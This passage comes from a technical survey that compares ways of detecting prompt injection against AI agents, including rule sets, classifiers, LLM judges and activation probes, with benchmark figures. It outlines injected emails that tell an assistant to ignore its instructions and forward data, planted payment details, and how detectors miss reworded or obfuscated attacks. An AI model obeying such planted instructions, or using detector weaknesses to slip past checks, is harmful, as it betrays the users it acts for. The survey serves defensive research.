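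In the training data, Corll matched each group of attacks with harmless texts of the same language, format and topic and of similar length. Without this matching, models relied on fragments of words like "secret", "password" and "confidential", which indicate a sensitive subject but not an attack. In an earlier version of the project, stricter sorting of the data cut false alarms from 356 to 62 with the same kind of model, although the second test set was about a fifth smaller. Corll also found that nearly a fifth of the test set had leaked into the training data of a comparison model, which would have made that model look far better than it was.

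Corll's final model, trained on 5,000 examples, caught 96.0% of the attacks among 524 held-out cases, and about 88% of its flags were correct. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model caught 44.4% of the same attacks. The comparison favours Corll's model because its training and test examples came from the same curated collection. Prompt Guard 2 is also designed to detect only explicit overrides, while Corll's test included seven other kinds of attack.

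### Five texts under a rule and a small model

The texts, weights and scores in this example are invented for illustration. The rule flags any text that contains "ignore", "disregard" or "override". The model gives each listed word a value of 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, which keeps the arithmetic simpler than TF-IDF. Its constant b is −2.0, and its weights are:

| ignore | instructions | assistant | forward | password | confirm | whitespace | meeting |
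|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

The model flags a text if p is above 0.5. The first two texts are attacks, described here in outline, and the other three are harmless.

| Text | Weighted words in it | z | p | Rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email telling an assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the thread | assistant, ignore, instructions, forward | 4.3 | 0.99 | Caught | Caught |
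| Email making the same request of an assistant without any word on the rule's list | assistant, forward | 0.8 | 0.69 | Missed | Caught |
| "This option makes the parser ignore whitespace." | ignore, whitespace | −2.5 | 0.08 | False alarm | Passed |
| "The budget meeting is now on Tuesday at ten." | meeting | −3.5 | 0.03 | Passed | Passed |
| "Please confirm your new password to finish signing in." | password, confirm | 1.0 | 0.73 | Passed | False alarm |

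The rule misses the second email, which contains none of the rule's words, and flags the documentation because it contains one of them. A narrower rule that also required "instructions" soon after "ignore" would stop flagging the documentation but still miss the second email.

The model gets both of these right. "Whitespace" outweighs "ignore" in the documentation, and "assistant" and "forward" are enough to flag the second email. But adding up words this way also produces a false alarm on the password message, the kind of error Corll found in models trained on poorly matched data. The password message scores higher than the second email, so any threshold that catches the email also flags the message. Fixing this would require other features or different training data.

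### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors. Unlike the model behind a chatbot, it doesn't write a reply. ProtectAI v2 and both Prompt Guard 2 models are based on versions of DeBERTa, an encoder that Microsoft trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

The tokenizer first splits the input into tokens, and the encoder looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with information from the tokens on both sides of it. "Ignore" therefore ends up with one vector before "whitespace" and a different one before "your instructions". A final layer takes the vector of a special token that represents the whole text and computes two numbers, z₀ for harmless and z₁ for injection. The probability of an injection is

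p = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀))).

This last step has the same form as logistic regression. The advantage comes from the earlier layers, which can represent a word's context as well as its presence. Developers make a detector by training the encoder further on labelled examples, which raises p for injections and lowers it for harmless text.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for English text that the company chose after testing more than 20 configurations. The company reports that on 20,000 prompts from datasets the detector wasn't trained on, it had 99.7% recall and 95.3% accuracy, and 91.6% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about half the prompts were harmless and that the detector wrongly flagged roughly 9% of those. The company advises against using it on system prompts because it produces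 false alarms on them.

Meta reduced false alarms on unfamiliar text by changing how it trained Prompt Guard 2. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, Meta added a penalty for large negative "energy" on harmless prompts. Energy becomes strongly negative when the model's raw outputs are large, so the penalty makes the model less likely to fit its harmless training examples too closely.

On Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%. The AUROC rose much less, from 0.987 to 0.998. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught 88.7% at the same false positive rate, but its AUROC fell to 0.942 on multilingual text because its base encoder has no multilingual version. These are Meta's own results on direct attacks, and they don't measure how well the models detect injections in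 tool outputs.

### Speed, cost and upkeep

| Method | Speed and hardware | How to audit a flag | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Almost no delay on an ordinary processor | Read the pattern that matched | Write patterns for new phrasings and languages; narrow those that match ordinary text |
| Similarity to stored attacks | One pass through an embedding model, then a search | Look at the nearest stored attack | Add vectors of new attacks without retraining |
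| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Usually under a millisecond on an ordinary processor | List the contribution of each word | Label new examples and retrain, usually in minutes |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 19 to 92 milliseconds per 512-token window on an A100 for the Prompt Guard 2 models | Test variations of the text; no weight corresponds to a single word | Label new examples, retrain on a graphics processor and set the threshold again |

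A classifier's speed depends on the machine it runs on. In Corll's tests, Meta's smaller Prompt Guard 2 model had a median time of 49 milliseconds, but one request in twenty took 324 milliseconds or more. The hosting service Groq charges $0.04 per million tokens for the larger model, so scanning a text of 20,000 tokens costs less than a tenth of a cent. Most developers are probably more concerned about delay and the work of checking false alarms than about price.

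Corll gives another reason to use a simple model for the first check, which must run on every request. If the first detector is a language model that follows instructions, the text it checks may contain instructions for it. None of the four methods in the table follows instructions, so this argument applies to LLM judges more than to encoders. An attacker can still look for wording that scores low with any of the four.

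### PIDS-Bench: rules and classifiers on the same prompts

The most complete comparison of these methods is *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark that Shire and Kim (2026) published in IEEE Access. They tested a rule set and seven other detectors on the same prompts. Their main dataset has 35,000 English prompts, slightly more than half of them injections. They used 27,093 prompts for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for the main test.

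About half of the injections came from three public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini generated the rest by rewording known attacks. The harmless prompts came mainly from four public collections of chatbot instructions, and GPT-4o-mini reworded all of those too. Shire and Kim kept every variant of a prompt in the same part of the data, so that the test would not include near copies of the prompts used to train the detectors.

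They also built sets of prompts to test particular weaknesses:

- **Hard harmless prompts:** 1,472 prompts that discuss security, system prompts or model behaviour without attacking anything. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections, selecting them by topic, and wrote the other 600 themselves.
- **Obfuscated attacks:** 405 injections from the main test with altered, substituted or invisible characters.
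- **New subjects:** 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them injections.
- **New formats:** 1,998 prompts wrapped in JSON, padded with other text or preceded by a line resembling a system instruction.

A fifth set had a more even mix of attack types, to check whether a good average hid poor detection of some types. The two encoders that Shire and Kim trained caught at least 95.8% of the attacks of each type.

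The rule set used keywords and regular expressions to catch override phrases, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play triggers and signs of encoded text. Shire and Kim settled the rules before the test and meant them as a lower bound. They trained three detectors on their own data: TF-IDF with logistic regression, DeBERTa-v3, and DistilBERT, a smaller encoder. The four existing detectors were ProtectAI v2, DeBERTa-PI from the company deepset, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, and Llama Guard 3-1B, a general content-safety model from Meta.

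The main measure is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are injections:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

All the learned detectors in the table ran at a threshold of 0.5 or their default setting. The figures for DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 are averages over five training runs.

| Detector | F1, main test | FPR, all hard harmless prompts | FPR, hard harmless prompts from public collections | Recall, obfuscated attacks |
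|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.067 | 22.9% | not reported | not reported |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.966 | 40.9% | 46.2% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 46.1% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% | 31.4% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 21.6% | 8.3% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 82.5% | 97.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15.1% | 10.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18.0% | 23.7% | 48.4% |

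### Why the rules did so badly

On the main test, the rules flagged no harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of the injections. On the hard harmless prompts, which are about security, they flagged 337 of 1,472 (23%), more than six times the rate at which they caught injections. Shire and Kim conclude that the vocabulary of security topics is itself a source of false alarms, since the rules were not trained and so could not have learned misleading associations.

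The 3.5% probably understates what rules can do. Shire and Kim used a separate rule-based program to sort the injections by type, and it classed 29% of them as direct overrides. A broader rule set could presumably have caught many of those, though it might also have flagged more harmless text. The 3.5% comes from one narrow list, and a carefully maintained commercial list might do much better.

### High scores and many false alarms

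DeBERTa-v3 had the best F1 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged nearly a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. A developer who looked only at the main test would not have seen this higher false positive rate.

The logistic model shows how this can happen, because its weights can be inspected. Terms with high positive weights included "tool" (5.88), "internal" (5.83), "disregard" (5.18), "system" (5.11) and "instructions" (4.53). Some common words, including "and", "the" and "you", had even higher weights, which suggests that the model also learned differences in style between the attacks and the harmless prompts. Words referring to systems, tools or context appeared in 39.2% of the harmless prompts from public collections. The model assigned an injection probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists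 attacks. Shire and Kim didn't test whether the encoders rely on similar cues, but the encoders' errors are consistent with that.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for their three trained detectors. No threshold in any training run gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the hard harmless prompts from public collections. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest average FPR was 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the logistic model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

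The reason is the same as for the password message in the invented example. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the hard harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, as high as it gave real attacks. DistilBERT could flag fewer than 10% of all the hard harmless prompts, but it then caught only 78.9% of injections, and this required choosing the threshold using the test answers.

DeBERTa-v3's best threshold was also unstable, ranging from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, while the logistic model's was always 0.518. Performance barely changed from run to run, but a developer who retrains an encoder can't assume the old threshold will still work.

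The existing detectors had this weakness to different degrees. ProtectAI v2 flagged 8.3% of the hard harmless prompts from public collections, but 41.0% of those that Shire and Kim wrote. It also missed more attacks than the three detectors trained for the benchmark, with a recall of 85.8% on the main test. Protect AI had trained it partly on one of the four collections that supplied the benchmark's harmless prompts, which may have improved its results on the main test. Shire and Kim advise against ranking detectors across groups, because the groups differ in training data and in how their thresholds were set.

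### Disguised text, new subjects and new formats

TF-IDF with logistic regression caught 96.5% of the attacks obfuscated with altered characters, and the two encoders trained on the benchmark caught nearly 99%. All three were trained on the same kinds of alteration, so the test doesn't show how well they would detect unfamiliar ones.

Prompt Guard 2 caught only 32.4% of the obfuscated attacks, but it also caught 36.9% of the injections in the main test, so its main difficulty was with the attacks themselves rather than the obfuscation. Shire and Kim describe it as a broad safety classifier, but it is built to detect explicit overrides, and many of the benchmark's injections use role-play or false context instead. Part of the low score therefore reflects a difference between what the classifier and the benchmark count as an injection.

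On programming topics, which were new to the detectors, DistilBERT's recall dropped to 43.5%, while the logistic model still caught 91.6% of attacks. On legal texts, which were also new, both caught nearly every attack but flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

Format changes had the largest effect on false alarms. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 71.9% of harmless prompts wrapped in JSON, 79.6% of those padded with other text and 91.8% of those with a system-like first line. These prompts came from the hard harmless set, where it already flagged 38.3% without the changes, so ordinary JSON would presumably cause fewer false alarms. The increase still matters for agents because their tools often return JSON.

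### Adding hard harmless examples to training

An obvious remedy is to train the detector on more harmless text that resembles an attack. In *PIGuard*, Li, Liu and colleagues had already tested existing detectors on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts, and found a bias towards trigger words. Shire and Kim added 419 examples of harmless, security-related text to their training data and retrained both encoders.

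| Measure | DeBERTa-v3, before | DeBERTa-v3, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, hard harmless prompts written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, hard harmless prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1, main test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, new subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

False alarms almost disappeared on the prompts written for the benchmark, which resembled the new training examples. False alarms hardly changed on prompts from public collections, and the drop for DistilBERT over five training runs could be due to chance. The number of added examples (100, 200, 300 or 419) made no consistent difference. A developer who tested the improved detector only on prompts like the added examples would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

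Part of the remaining problem comes from the prompts' grammar. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that contained an instruction-like construction, such as assigning the model a role, and 24.7% of the rest. The source of a prompt had a smaller, separate effect. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 37.0% of the hard harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 4.7% of those from Dolly, a collection of written instructions.

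The training data may explain some of that difference. GPT-4o-mini had reworded the harmless training prompts from public collections, whereas the LMSYS prompts in the stress test were in the users' original words. The detectors may have learned to treat tidy, machine-written prose as a sign of harmlessness. Shire and Kim didn't test this. They also didn't try adding harmless examples from the same kind of source as the public prompts, which might work better than adding purpose-written ones.

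### What the benchmark leaves open

PIDS-Bench contains only single English prompts, so it doesn't test multi-step conversations or attackers who revise their text after a failure. Some of its injections imitate tool responses, but none of the inputs come from a running agent. On real tool outputs, a threshold set on one group of applications may work poorly on others. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a TF-IDF filter stopped 87% of successful attacks on new applications when its threshold was set on those applications' traffic, but only 38% when the threshold came from its training applications.

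Shire and Kim selected the hard harmless prompts for their difficult topics, so the false-alarm rates also don't predict how often false alarms would occur in everyday use. A travel assistant would probably receive few such prompts, while a security company's help desk would probably receive many. Even on ordinary prompts, most flags are wrong when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that if one prompt in a thousand were an injection, only 7% of DeBERTa-v3's flags would be correct.

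In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared word-based models, embedding-based models and encoders on several datasets, and also found that no kind of detector did best on every test. Encoders did best on data like their training data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simple word-based model remained competitive on a set of deliberately difficult cases. Encoders are therefore a reasonable default for free text, though a developer should test a logistic model on the application's own inputs before accepting an encoder's extra delay.

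### Where rules remain useful

As a general filter for free text, rules add little to a good classifier. If a harness flags every text that either method flags, the rules can raise the detection rate by no more than their own detection rate. The PIDS-Bench rule set would add at most 3.5 percentage points on the main test, and it could raise the false alarm rate on hard harmless prompts by up to 22.9 points.

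Rules work better as one signal among several. Akinrele and Gowda turned signs of an attack, such as attempts to imitate a system prompt or redefine the model's role, into explicit features and combined them with learned detectors. The gains were modest but consistent in some settings, and in harder cases the features improved results at low false-positive rates. The features also show a reviewer why an input was flagged, which an encoder's score doesn't.

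Pattern matching also lets an engineer block an exact attack text within minutes of seeing it circulate, long before anyone has collected enough examples to retrain a classifier. Exact strings rarely match ordinary writing by accident, but they do match articles that quote the attack, as in the Common Crawl searches. Those matches are acceptable if they only lead to a closer look, but they are a serious nuisance if every match blocks a page.

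Rules work best when developers can specify what an input should contain instead of listing what it shouldn't. The format checks that protect database fields also work on the fixed fields of a tool output, such as a temperature or a start time. A pattern that accepts only a number or a date rejects an injected sentence in any wording or language, with almost no false alarms if the developer specified the format correctly. Many tool outputs contain both fixed fields and free text, so a harness can check the fixed fields with rules and send only the descriptions, notes and message bodies to a classifier.

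## What does a detector gain from knowing the user's task?

Suppose an issue in a public code repository says to delete an old configuration file and restart the server. Doing this is part of the job if a user has asked an agent to work through the open issues. But if the user has only asked how many issues are open, an agent that deletes the file is acting on a stranger's instruction.

A rule or a trained text classifier scores only the text, so it gives the sentence the same score in both cases. If such a sentence were legitimate in 70 cases out of 100 and an injection in 30, the detector could flag all of them and raise 70 false alarms, or pass all of them and miss 30 injections. More training wouldn't help, because the text doesn't include the user's task. A detector that also receives the user's request u can compute f(w, u) instead of f(w) and score the same window differently for different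 tasks.

### Instructions that fit the task

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its labels. It compares each input x with the higher-priority instruction s that sets the task. If x is a tool result, s is the user's request. If x is a user's message, s is the developer's system prompt. A misaligned instruction is meant to override the task that s sets, while an aligned instruction is consistent with it. A non-instruction input, such as a tool result that only reports facts, neither supports nor contradicts s. In the paper's example of an aligned instruction, a writing assistant's grammar tool returns advice to simplify complex sentences. The advice is phrased as a command, but it helps with the user's task.

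To separate the classes, a language model processes s and x together, and AlignSentinel records how much attention each token of x pays to each token of s. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer produces 1,024 such values for every pair of tokens. Let zᵢⱼ be the list of values for token i of x and token j of s. The simpler version of the detector averages the lists over all pairs,

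z̄ = (1 / (|x| |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ,

where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens. A small neural network then turns z̄ into a probability for each class. A second version passes every zᵢⱼ through the first layers of the network before averaging, which keeps more of the detail in individual pairs. The method can work because misaligned inputs pay less attention to s than the other two kinds do.

According to Jia and colleagues, common benchmarks such as AgentDojo contain no aligned instructions, so they used GPT-4o to write a new benchmark. It covers 80 agents, ten in each of eight domains, including coding, shopping and messaging. Half of each agent's roughly 400 tool results contain misaligned instructions, a quarter contain aligned ones and a quarter contain none. For each domain, Jia and colleagues trained a detector on eight agents and tested it on the other two.

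On average, the second version flagged 1% of the harmless tool results and missed 2% to 3% of the misaligned ones, depending on which of three small open models supplied the attention values. Most of its errors confused the two harmless classes with each other, which doesn't matter for security. It did almost as well when Jia and colleagues trained it on four domains and tested it on the other four. On IHEval, an existing benchmark of conflicting instructions, it made almost no errors on tool results. It missed 4% to 10% of the conflicts in user messages that had to obey a rule in the system prompt.

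The comparison with other detectors is less clear. Prompt Guard 2, which focuses narrowly on explicit overrides, missed at least 70% of the misaligned tool results in every domain. A more informative baseline is a classifier that Jia and colleagues retrained on the same data but that doesn't consider which instruction has priority. It missed none of the misaligned tool results in five of the eight domains and at most 17% in the others, and it flagged at most 3% of harmless results. A detector can therefore probably recognize many of GPT-4o's injected tool results by their wording, without knowing the task. Knowing the governing instruction seems to matter much more for user messages, where the same kind of request can obey or break the system prompt. On those, the retrained classifier missed up to 72% of the conflicts in a domain and flagged up to 25% of the harmless messages.

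An instruction that fits the task can still come from an attacker. If a user asks an agent to choose a hotel, an attacker can plant a sentence recommending one, and that sentence fits the request. AlignSentinel also needs a model whose attention values are accessible, so a developer whose agent runs on a closed model would have to run a second, open model on every input.

### PromptArmor: asking a language model

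An LLM judge needs no access to a model's internals. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts existing models to look for injections, without training them further. In its illustration, a user asks an agent to make a payment based on a recent transaction, and the transaction history contains a planted instruction. The judge receives the returned data together with the agent's prompts and decides whether the data contains an injection. If it does, the judge also copies out the injected passage. Ordinary code then deletes that passage, and the agent continues with the rest. Because models often change spaces or punctuation when they copy text, the code looks for the same words in the same order and ignores whatever lies between them.

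Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal, using four types of attack and an agent based on GPT-4.1. In the table, an attack on a combination counts as successful if at least one of the four types achieves the attacker's goal. The last two rows show their results for earlier detectors.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
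|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 84.3% | 11.2% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 99.8% | 0.1% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 99.5% | 0.3% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 78.0% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 51.2% | 0.1% | 46.4% | 38.6% |

With the three newer judges, the agent completed more tasks under attack than with no defence, because the deletion usually left the data the agent needed. That is a clear advantage over withholding the whole tool result. The false-positive rates are less impressive than they look, because if AgentDojo's harmless tool results contain no aligned instructions, as Jia and colleagues maintain, a judge that flagged every instruction would score just as well. So the test doesn't show what the judge would do with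 the repository issue.

Deletion can also lose content the user needs, and a security test doesn't reveal that loss. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid carrying out an injected instruction by treating it as data or by suppressing it. Both look secure, but suppression loses content. If a user asks an agent to report everything a suspicious email says, deleting the injection removes the part that matters most. AgentDojo's task score would reveal the loss only if the task needed the deleted text.

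Corll's warning that the checked text may contain instructions for the detector applies to any LLM judge. The risk is plausible because GPT-4.1, as an undefended agent, carried out more than half of the attackers' goals. But it may matter less than expected, because GPT-4.1 missed only 0.13% of the injected data as a judge. The agent is prompted to use the data for a task, whereas the judge is prompted to look for instructions in it. A judge also needs no tools, so an attacker can directly cause only a wrong verdict, but that lets the injection through to an agent that does have tools. However, the four attacks in the table were written to mislead agents, not judges. Shi and colleagues report that an automated attack that adapted to the judge also rarely succeeded, but a determined human attacker is a harder test.

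### How much depends on the prompt and the model

When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 what prompt injection was, it couldn't explain the term. As a detector, it caught 39.8% of injected tool results and flagged 0.06% of clean ones when its prompt didn't define prompt injection. With a definition, it caught 84.3% and flagged 11.2%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worked equally well with the different prompts that Shi and colleagues tried, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

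The size of the judge model also affects its error rates. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the version with 0.6 billion parameters flagged 62.6% of clean tool results. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 75.7% of injected ones. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 26.6%, or 15.8% with reasoning. Only the 32-billion-parameter version came close to GPT-4.1. A developer who replaces a large judge with a small one to save money can't assume the published error rates still apply.

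A second evaluation of PromptArmor gave much worse results. *AgentWatcher* tested it on 200 AgentDojo cases, using the implementation in PIArena, a platform for testing defences. PromptArmor reduced the attack success rate only from 22% to 14% or 15%, depending on the attack. It made almost no difference on long government reports, where attacks succeeded about 85% to 89% of the time with or without it. The two evaluations also used different agent models and counted successes differently, but neither difference explains why the judge missed so many attacks. A weaker judge model or a different prompt is the more likely cause. PromptArmor's figures therefore apply only to the judge models and prompts tested.

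### AgentWatcher: explicit rules for a small part of the context

AgentWatcher gives its judge a written list of rules that define an injection. Unlike PromptArmor, which checks data before the agent receives it, AgentWatcher runs after the agent has chosen an action and checks the text that most influenced the choice. The harness has to hold the action back until the judge returns a verdict.

To find the influential text, an open model processes the user's task, the outside content and the proposed action. Let a(i) be the average attention that the tokens of the action pay to token i of the content. AgentWatcher averages this over windows of ten tokens,

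S(i) = (1/10) Σ a(i + k), summed over k = 0 to 9,

and takes the window with the highest score, along with 150 tokens before it and 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three separate passages, about 630 tokens in total. Keeping the surrounding text makes it less likely that an injection is cut in two.

The judge receives these passages, a one-sentence summary of the user's task, the proposed action and the rules. It gives a brief explanation, answers yes or no, and copies out any injection it finds. By default it is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples.

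AgentWatcher's main tests measure attack success and task completion, not detection and false-positive rates. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% for the standard attack and to zero for a stronger one, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73% to 71%. On InjecAgent, the attack success rate fell from 24% to 4% for the basic attacks and from 28% to 1% for the enhanced ones. On AgentDojo, a judge that received the whole context did about as well as one that received only the text selected as influential. Selecting that text helped more with long code files, where it cut one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%.

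Ten of the rules describe injections, such as requests for secrets or for work beyond the user's task. Further rules for agents with tools add exceptions. An instruction that the agent must follow to complete the task is not an injection, and neither is content from a source the user named. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, Alice's instructions count as harmless.

That last exception would prevent many false alarms, but it relies on the named source being trustworthy. In the earlier budget example, the user had asked for a summary of the email thread, so a literal reading of the exception would allow the planted request to forward it, while the rule against work beyond the user's task would prohibit it. A developer can find and fix such a conflict between explicit rules, which would be hard with a trained classifier. Until that happens, the judge has to decide which rule takes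 priority.

When lists written by GPT-4o-mini replaced the rules, attack success on AgentDojo stayed at or below 1%. The agent completed 65% to 71% of its tasks when there was no attack, depending on the list, so the wording affected usefulness more than safety. For AgentDyn, the researchers added a rule that personal details such as bank account numbers are not injections in themselves. AgentWatcher then stopped every attack there, but the agent completed only 48.3% of its tasks when there was no attack. The researchers acknowledge that harmless instructions can be inherently hard to tell from malicious ones.

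### Paying for a model call

Each AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, about 90 times as long as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model needs for a 512-token window. An agent that made ten tool calls would wait 82 seconds if AgentWatcher checked all of them. PromptArmor also needs at least one model call for every tool result, although Shi and colleagues don't report how long it takes.

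The researchers propose running AgentWatcher only before risky actions. A coding agent could read files and run tests without a check, but would need one before running shell commands, publishing code or using credentials. *CausalArmor* similarly argues against cleaning every input, because this takes time and harms performance even when nobody is attacking. When the agent is about to take a privileged action, it checks whether a piece of untrusted text has replaced the user's request as the decisive reason for that action.

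Checking only risky actions saves most of the computation, but it misses injections that work without one. For example, an injected web page might make the agent give the user a false summary, and writing a summary is unlikely to be classed as risky. A fast text classifier on every input could catch some of these injections.

### CourtGuard: several judges arguing

If one judge makes mistakes, a developer might try several. In *CourtGuard*, Wu and Maslowski (2025) had one model argue that a text was an injection, another argue that it was harmless, and a third give the verdict. They compared this with a single judge, using three models small enough to run on a local computer. They tested 5,000 injection emails from a public attack competition and 330 harmless texts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks. None of the judges received a user's task, so the comparison doesn't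 show whether knowing the task helps.

| Model | Injections caught, one judge | Injections caught, CourtGuard | Harmless texts flagged, one judge | Harmless texts flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, the debate reduced false alarms but also let many more attacks through. This looks more like the effect of raising a threshold than of better judgement, and it takes three model calls instead of one. Phi-4-mini caught more attacks with CourtGuard but still missed three quarters. Wu and Maslowski tuned the prompts on Gemma and reused them for the other two models, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. They also note that even a single judge can take several seconds on a local computer.

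### Testing what the text does to a model

A detector can check a text by giving it to a model and observing the result, rather than asking the model about the text. In known-answer detection, the detector tells a model to output a secret key that the detector already knows, then supplies the text. If the key is missing from the output, the text has probably diverted the model. A model that resists the injection will still return the key, so the detector misses the attack. DataSentinel, as Shi and colleagues describe it, therefore fine-tunes the test model to be easier to divert. The training adapts injected text to evade the test while teaching the model to omit the key whenever such text is present.

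*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes CheckTool, which looks for a tool call instead of a missing key. CheckTool gives a tool result to the model and checks whether the model responds by calling a tool. If it doesn't, the result goes on to the agent unchanged. If it does, the harness can return an error, or it can give the model the text and the name of the tool it called and have it remove whatever triggered the call.

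Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a harmless email in which a colleague writes, "Please send the revised budget to Dana by Thursday." DataSentinel passes the email if its test model outputs a required key, such as 4817. If the model starts drafting a message to Dana and omits the key, DataSentinel raises a false alarm. Making the model easier to divert presumably makes this more likely. CheckTool passes the email if the model merely comments on it. If the model calls the mail tool, CheckTool treats the email as suspicious and may delete the sentence, so the summary would omit the deadline. Neither verdict depends on the user's request. If the user had asked the agent to do what the email says, CheckTool might delete the instruction the agent needed.

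DataSentinel's results suggest that this problem is real. It flagged only 0.1% of clean results in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test. But Jia and colleagues' benchmark includes aligned instructions, and there it flagged 46% of the harmless tool results in the language domain and 48% in entertainment. In the AgentWatcher tests on long documents, adding DataSentinel reduced performance on a passage-finding task from 100% to 8%, even though the documents contained no attack.

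Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how CheckTool affects an agent's work. They also combined CheckTool with ParseData, which has the model specify what data to expect from a tool and in what format, then passes on only the data that fits.

| Agent model | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | With CheckTool | With ParseData, then CheckTool | Success of the strongest attack, no defence | With ParseData, then CheckTool |
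|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 53.6% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 33.0% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% | 42.3% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

The combination stopped almost every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks when there was no attack. CheckTool alone halved the number of tasks Qwen3 completed. Yu and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning made more mistakes with CheckTool, because they mistook ordinary data for a trigger and removed information the agent needed. A better model may therefore make CheckTool worse, the opposite of what Shi and colleagues found for PromptArmor.

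CheckTool also misses attacks that change the data without triggering a new tool call. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds a false one that an attacker has planted. The agent was going to make the payment anyway, so no unexpected tool call occurs. Comparing the record with the user's request wouldn't help much either, because the task requires an email address. To catch the fraud, the harness would need to identify who wrote the record or check the address against another source.

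## Can an injection be detected in the agent's internal state?

PromptArmor and CheckTool need at least one extra model call for every tool result they check. But the agent's own model already processes each tool result before choosing the next action, and the values it computes may show whether the result contains an injection. A probe is a small classifier trained on those values. It adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's internal values. Recent tests show that a probe can score almost perfectly while responding largely to something other than the injection.

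### Hidden states and linear probes

As a language model processes its input, each layer computes a vector for every token. Researchers call these vectors hidden states or activations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images, has 28 layers, and each vector contains 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely has an obvious meaning, but together the numbers carry the information the model uses to predict the next token.

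A linear probe takes one hidden state h and computes

z = w · h + b,

where w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe then converts z into a probability p as in logistic regression, with hidden-state values in place of word counts. If z is 2, for example, p is 0.88, and a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags the input. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged.

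In the main studies of agents, h comes from the last token before the model begins its reply. By then the model has processed the newest tool output but hasn't started writing its next action. Unlike a text classifier, a probe therefore can't keep an injection out of the model's input, but the harness can still stop the agent before it acts.

### Three ways to use activations

TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2025, subtracts the model's activations before it reads outside content from its activations afterward, and looks for injections in the difference. Kale and Vishwanath note in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that this holds the conversation fixed. The user's request and the length of the conversation so far affect both sets of activations, so much of their influence should cancel out. But harmless text changes the activations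 too, so the detector still has to learn which changes indicate a new task.

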